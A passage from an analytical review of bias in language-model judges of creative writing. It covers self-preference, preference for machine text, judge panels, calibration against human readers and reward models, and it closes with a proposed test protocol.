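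Adding judges shrinks only the last term, the premium that judges give their own text. In the invented table with three writers and three judges, the premium falls from 0.10 to about 0.03. Leaving out the judge that wrote the text removes the premium, and the panel then chooses text by writers A, B and C 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. That is still 60% on average. If readers chose machine text 40% of the time, adding more judges like these would not close the 20-point gap.

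The product descriptions collected by Laurito and colleagues show the same problem in real data. All five judges chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time, so any average of their rates would also be at least 77%, while people chose those descriptions only 36% of the time.

A majority vote can strengthen a shared preference. If five judges each independently choose machine text in 60% of pairs, the majority will choose it in 68%. If each chooses it in 70%, the majority will choose it in 84%.

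Excluding judges related to the writer model also means that different panels judge different writers. A writer gains an advantage if its panel tends to give high scores, so researchers should first subtract each judge's general tendency to score high or low. They also need to know which models are related, which is difficult when one company trains its model on another's output.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested a majority vote of five judges from different families. On code, the vote cut GPT-5's self-preference ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On simple writing instructions, it made no significant difference for any of the five judges. GPT-5 had one vote of five, so its code could wrongly pass only if at least two other judges also passed it. Much of the remaining ratio may therefore reflect errors that are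 hard for any judge to spot.

The judges did share some errors, and voting can't correct an error that most of the panel makes. On code tests that every model had failed, their verdicts still agreed more than chance would predict, so they must have wrongly passed some of the same outputs.

The paper says that a panel benefits most from accurate judges and less from diverse families. But the regression it cites doesn't show which panels work best, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the panel's ratio. The coefficient for accuracy is also positive, which means that groups of more accurate judges had more self-preference.

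In that paper, dropping requirements on which judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference. Doing the same for machine-text preference could instead increase it, because the pairs that remain may be the ones where all the judges favor the machine text.

### Order and length

Showing each pair in both orders corrects only for position bias and doubles the number of judgments. Even then, position bias can hide part of a real preference.

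In the four-family experiment by Awuni and colleagues, Gemma judges used alone reached a different result from the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this largely to position bias, which left little stable preference to measure, rather than to extreme family bias. They recommend reporting how often each judge reverses its verdict.

Matching length is also a limited correction. Fein and colleagues sorted their pairs of Reddit stories into 100 groups by difference in length, then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often. A small judge trained without this step reached only 70% accuracy on the balanced test. Balancing the pairs this way leaves fewer of them, and it corrects for length even though a longer story may deserve to win because it develops its characters more fully. Two stories of equal length can still differ in style. Rewriting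 both in one style would reduce that difference but change the writing the judge is supposed to assess.

### Equal-quality pairs and separate choices

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce self-preference by changing the judge's instructions. To measure it, they looked for pairs of answers that were about equally good.

Twenty models answered 100 prompts, including requests for stories, poems and recipes. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. The scoring cost $77.81, while the researchers estimate that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

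The 0.25-point limit is tight for such noisy scores, since the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. As a check, three experts grouped 1,000 anonymous answers by quality. Their groupings matched the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were deliberately chosen to be close in quality.

Each of the 20 models then judged equal-quality pairs in both orders. The researchers counted a choice only if the judge made it both times:

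self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a designated answer by another model

The second rate comes from pairs in which the judge wrote neither answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had rates of 74.1% and 43.4%, for a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 19.3% and 42.2%, for a self-preference of −22.9 points. The judges were almost evenly split between positive and negative results, and only three were close to neutral.

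More capable judges were not reliably fairer. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Of these, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four favored others' answers by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

The baseline corrects for less than the paper claims. According to the formula, each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the second rate is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. Subtracting it accounts for indecision and position bias, but not for a style preference that judges share. If every judge preferred LongCat's style more strongly than the two scoring models did, LongCat would appear to favor itself. Comparing its choices with other judges' choices on the same answers would distinguish self-preference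 from a shared preference, and the baseline trials should already contain some of the necessary data.

The results for writing tasks are also unclear. One table gives Gemma 3 27B a self-preference of −12 points for text generation, and another gives +11.7. These figures can't show whether self-preference is stronger for creative work until the difference is explained.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues told judges to choose a winner on each of the five qualities before choosing one overall. This was meant to limit the influence of a familiar feature, such as formatting, on the overall verdict. They tested this on LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models, all of which had strongly favored their own answers. Average self-preference fell by 31.5%, and the judges could still distinguish clearly better answers from worse ones. Asking for an explanation before the verdict worked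 less well and sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, to about 9 points. Self-preference in the other three models must have fallen by an average of only 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure.

How the method worked is also unclear. According to the paper, the final verdict is the majority of the five choices, but the printed prompt allows the judges to output only one letter, based on overall quality. The judges therefore never wrote down the five choices.

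The method requires only a longer prompt. But models wrote all the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the method reduces the preference for machine-written text. The five qualities also suit advice better than fiction.

Direct comparison may contribute to self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that, on simple writing instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they checked requirements or scored each output separately.

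### Calibration against readers

Calibration means adjusting a judge's scores to match human ratings of the same texts. A simple version assumes:

judge's score = leniency + slope × readers' score + machine bonus

The bonus applies only to machine-written texts, so researchers need ratings of both human and machine texts to estimate it. With only machine texts, they cannot separate the bonus from a judge's leniency, and comparing the texts in pairs does not help because the bonus raises both scores equally.

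Calibrating a judge on machine stories alone can make it underrate human ones. In the Reddit study by Tutone and colleagues, readers gave the machine stories an average novelty score of 3.18, and the judge gave them 4.90. Calibrating the judge on these stories, with a slope of 1, would subtract 1.72 points from every score. Its average for machine stories would then match the readers' average, but its average for human stories would fall from 4.20 to 2.48, which is 0.55 points below the readers' 3.03.

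With reader ratings of both machine and human stories, the researchers could subtract 1.72 points from the machine stories' scores and 1.17 from the human stories' scores. But even with 441 reader ratings, the 95% interval for the 0.55-point difference runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Correcting the own-model premium as well would require enough ratings to estimate a separate premium for each combination of judge and writer, and new ratings whenever a new model is added.

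The choice of readers can matter more than the number of ratings. For the five-sentence stories studied by Ismayilzada and colleagues, a correction would have to lower the machine stories' scores by 0.66 points relative to the human stories' scores to match the lay readers' creativity gap, but by 3.10 points to match the experts' gap.

This correction also requires knowing who wrote each text, which is possible in an experiment but not always in a writing competition. It can't separate stories that all received a 5. It won't help a model that trains only on its own samples, because a flat bonus or adjustment applies equally to all of them and cancels out. Such training would need a correction for the features that make some samples look more machine-written than others.

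### Judges trained on readers' choices

Another option is to train a reward model, a judge whose scores are meant to predict people's choices. Fein and colleagues trained several on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more upvotes as the winner. To reduce noise, they kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvote counts differed by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that it couldn't have won by having more time to collect votes.

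The best reward models agreed with readers on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge. Writing out reasons before the verdict reduced the trained models' accuracy to 72%. The whole project, including failed runs, took only about 500 hours of graphics-processor time.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories from 40 of the prompts and used a reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers chose the top-rated story 57% of the time and the bottom-rated one 41% of the time. That is a modest success for a comparison of the best and worst stories, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

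None of these tests can detect machine-text preference, because people wrote both stories in every Reddit pair and models wrote both in the follow-up.

*EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges using human critiques, still uses LitBench's 2,480 test pairs, so its results on them have the same limit.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes both human-written and machine-written stories. Each of its 1,133 test items has one preferred story and three rejected ones. GPT-4o was the most accurate of 13 existing judges, at 66.3%. Four of the eight existing reward models, including one designed for writing, did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Existing judges were also significantly less accurate when the preferred story was human-written and the rejected ones were machine-written. The researchers interpret this as a preference for machine text. They did not test the LitBench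 reward models.

This is evidence that reward models can share the problem, but the test can't detect a bias toward human writing, because the human story is always the right answer in the human–machine comparisons. For the comparisons between machine stories, four language models usually ranked the stories before people checked the results, so the answers may partly reflect the models' preferences.

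Xia and colleagues' reward model, StoryReward, scored 75.0% overall and did better than existing judges on the human–machine comparisons. But it may have learned to favor human text, because about 30,000 of its 100,000 training pairs contained a human story, always labeled the better one, and a deliberately flawed machine rewrite. The researchers checked only 20 samples to see whether the human stories were in fact better. A language model also chose the winner in roughly half of all the training pairs.

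The researchers found that training directly on human and machine stories gave poor results, probably because the two groups were too easy to tell apart. To make the difference less obvious, they had two models continue the same human story and let one see the real continuation. They treated that model's version as the better one in about 10,000 pairs. This could reduce the risk of training a detector of machine writing instead of a judge of fiction. Testing StoryReward on pairs where readers preferred the machine story would show whether it did.

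A reward model described as "human-aligned" can also reflect other models' preferences. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains one such model for stories on both human preferences and the consensus of strong "teacher" models. If the teachers prefer machine-written text, the reward model could inherit that preference.

Even purely human data reflect the preferences of particular people. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that upvotes can reflect social motives as well as quality. StoryReward also learned from readership on Douban, a Chinese website, where popularity may not match literary merit. Training on experts' choices would cost more and could produce a judge that most readers disagree with.

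### A short test protocol

A test with two models from each of four families could measure all three preferences:

1. **Use the same prompts.** Have people and all eight models write stories from 100 new prompts. Use unpublished human stories, so that no judge has seen them in training.
2. **Match length.** Give every writer the same word range, and discard pairs that still differ greatly. Do not cut stories off to make them fit.
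3. **Judge blind.** Remove names and other obvious clues to authorship. Have all eight models compare each machine story with the human story from the same prompt, in both orders. This takes 12,800 judgments.
4. **Ask two groups of readers.** Have three experts and five lay readers compare the stories in a random sample of 200 pairs. At five minutes per comparison and $25 an hour, this would cost about $3,300, though experts may charge more.
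5. **Separate the preferences.** On the sampled pairs, subtract each reader group's share of machine choices from the judges' share to estimate machine-text preference. Then fit the two-way model to all the judgments, with one term for a judge's own text and another for its relative's.
6. **Test the correction on new prompts.** Estimate any adjustment on half the prompts and apply it to the other half. Include pairs where readers preferred the machine story, so that a judge can't pass by always choosing the human one.
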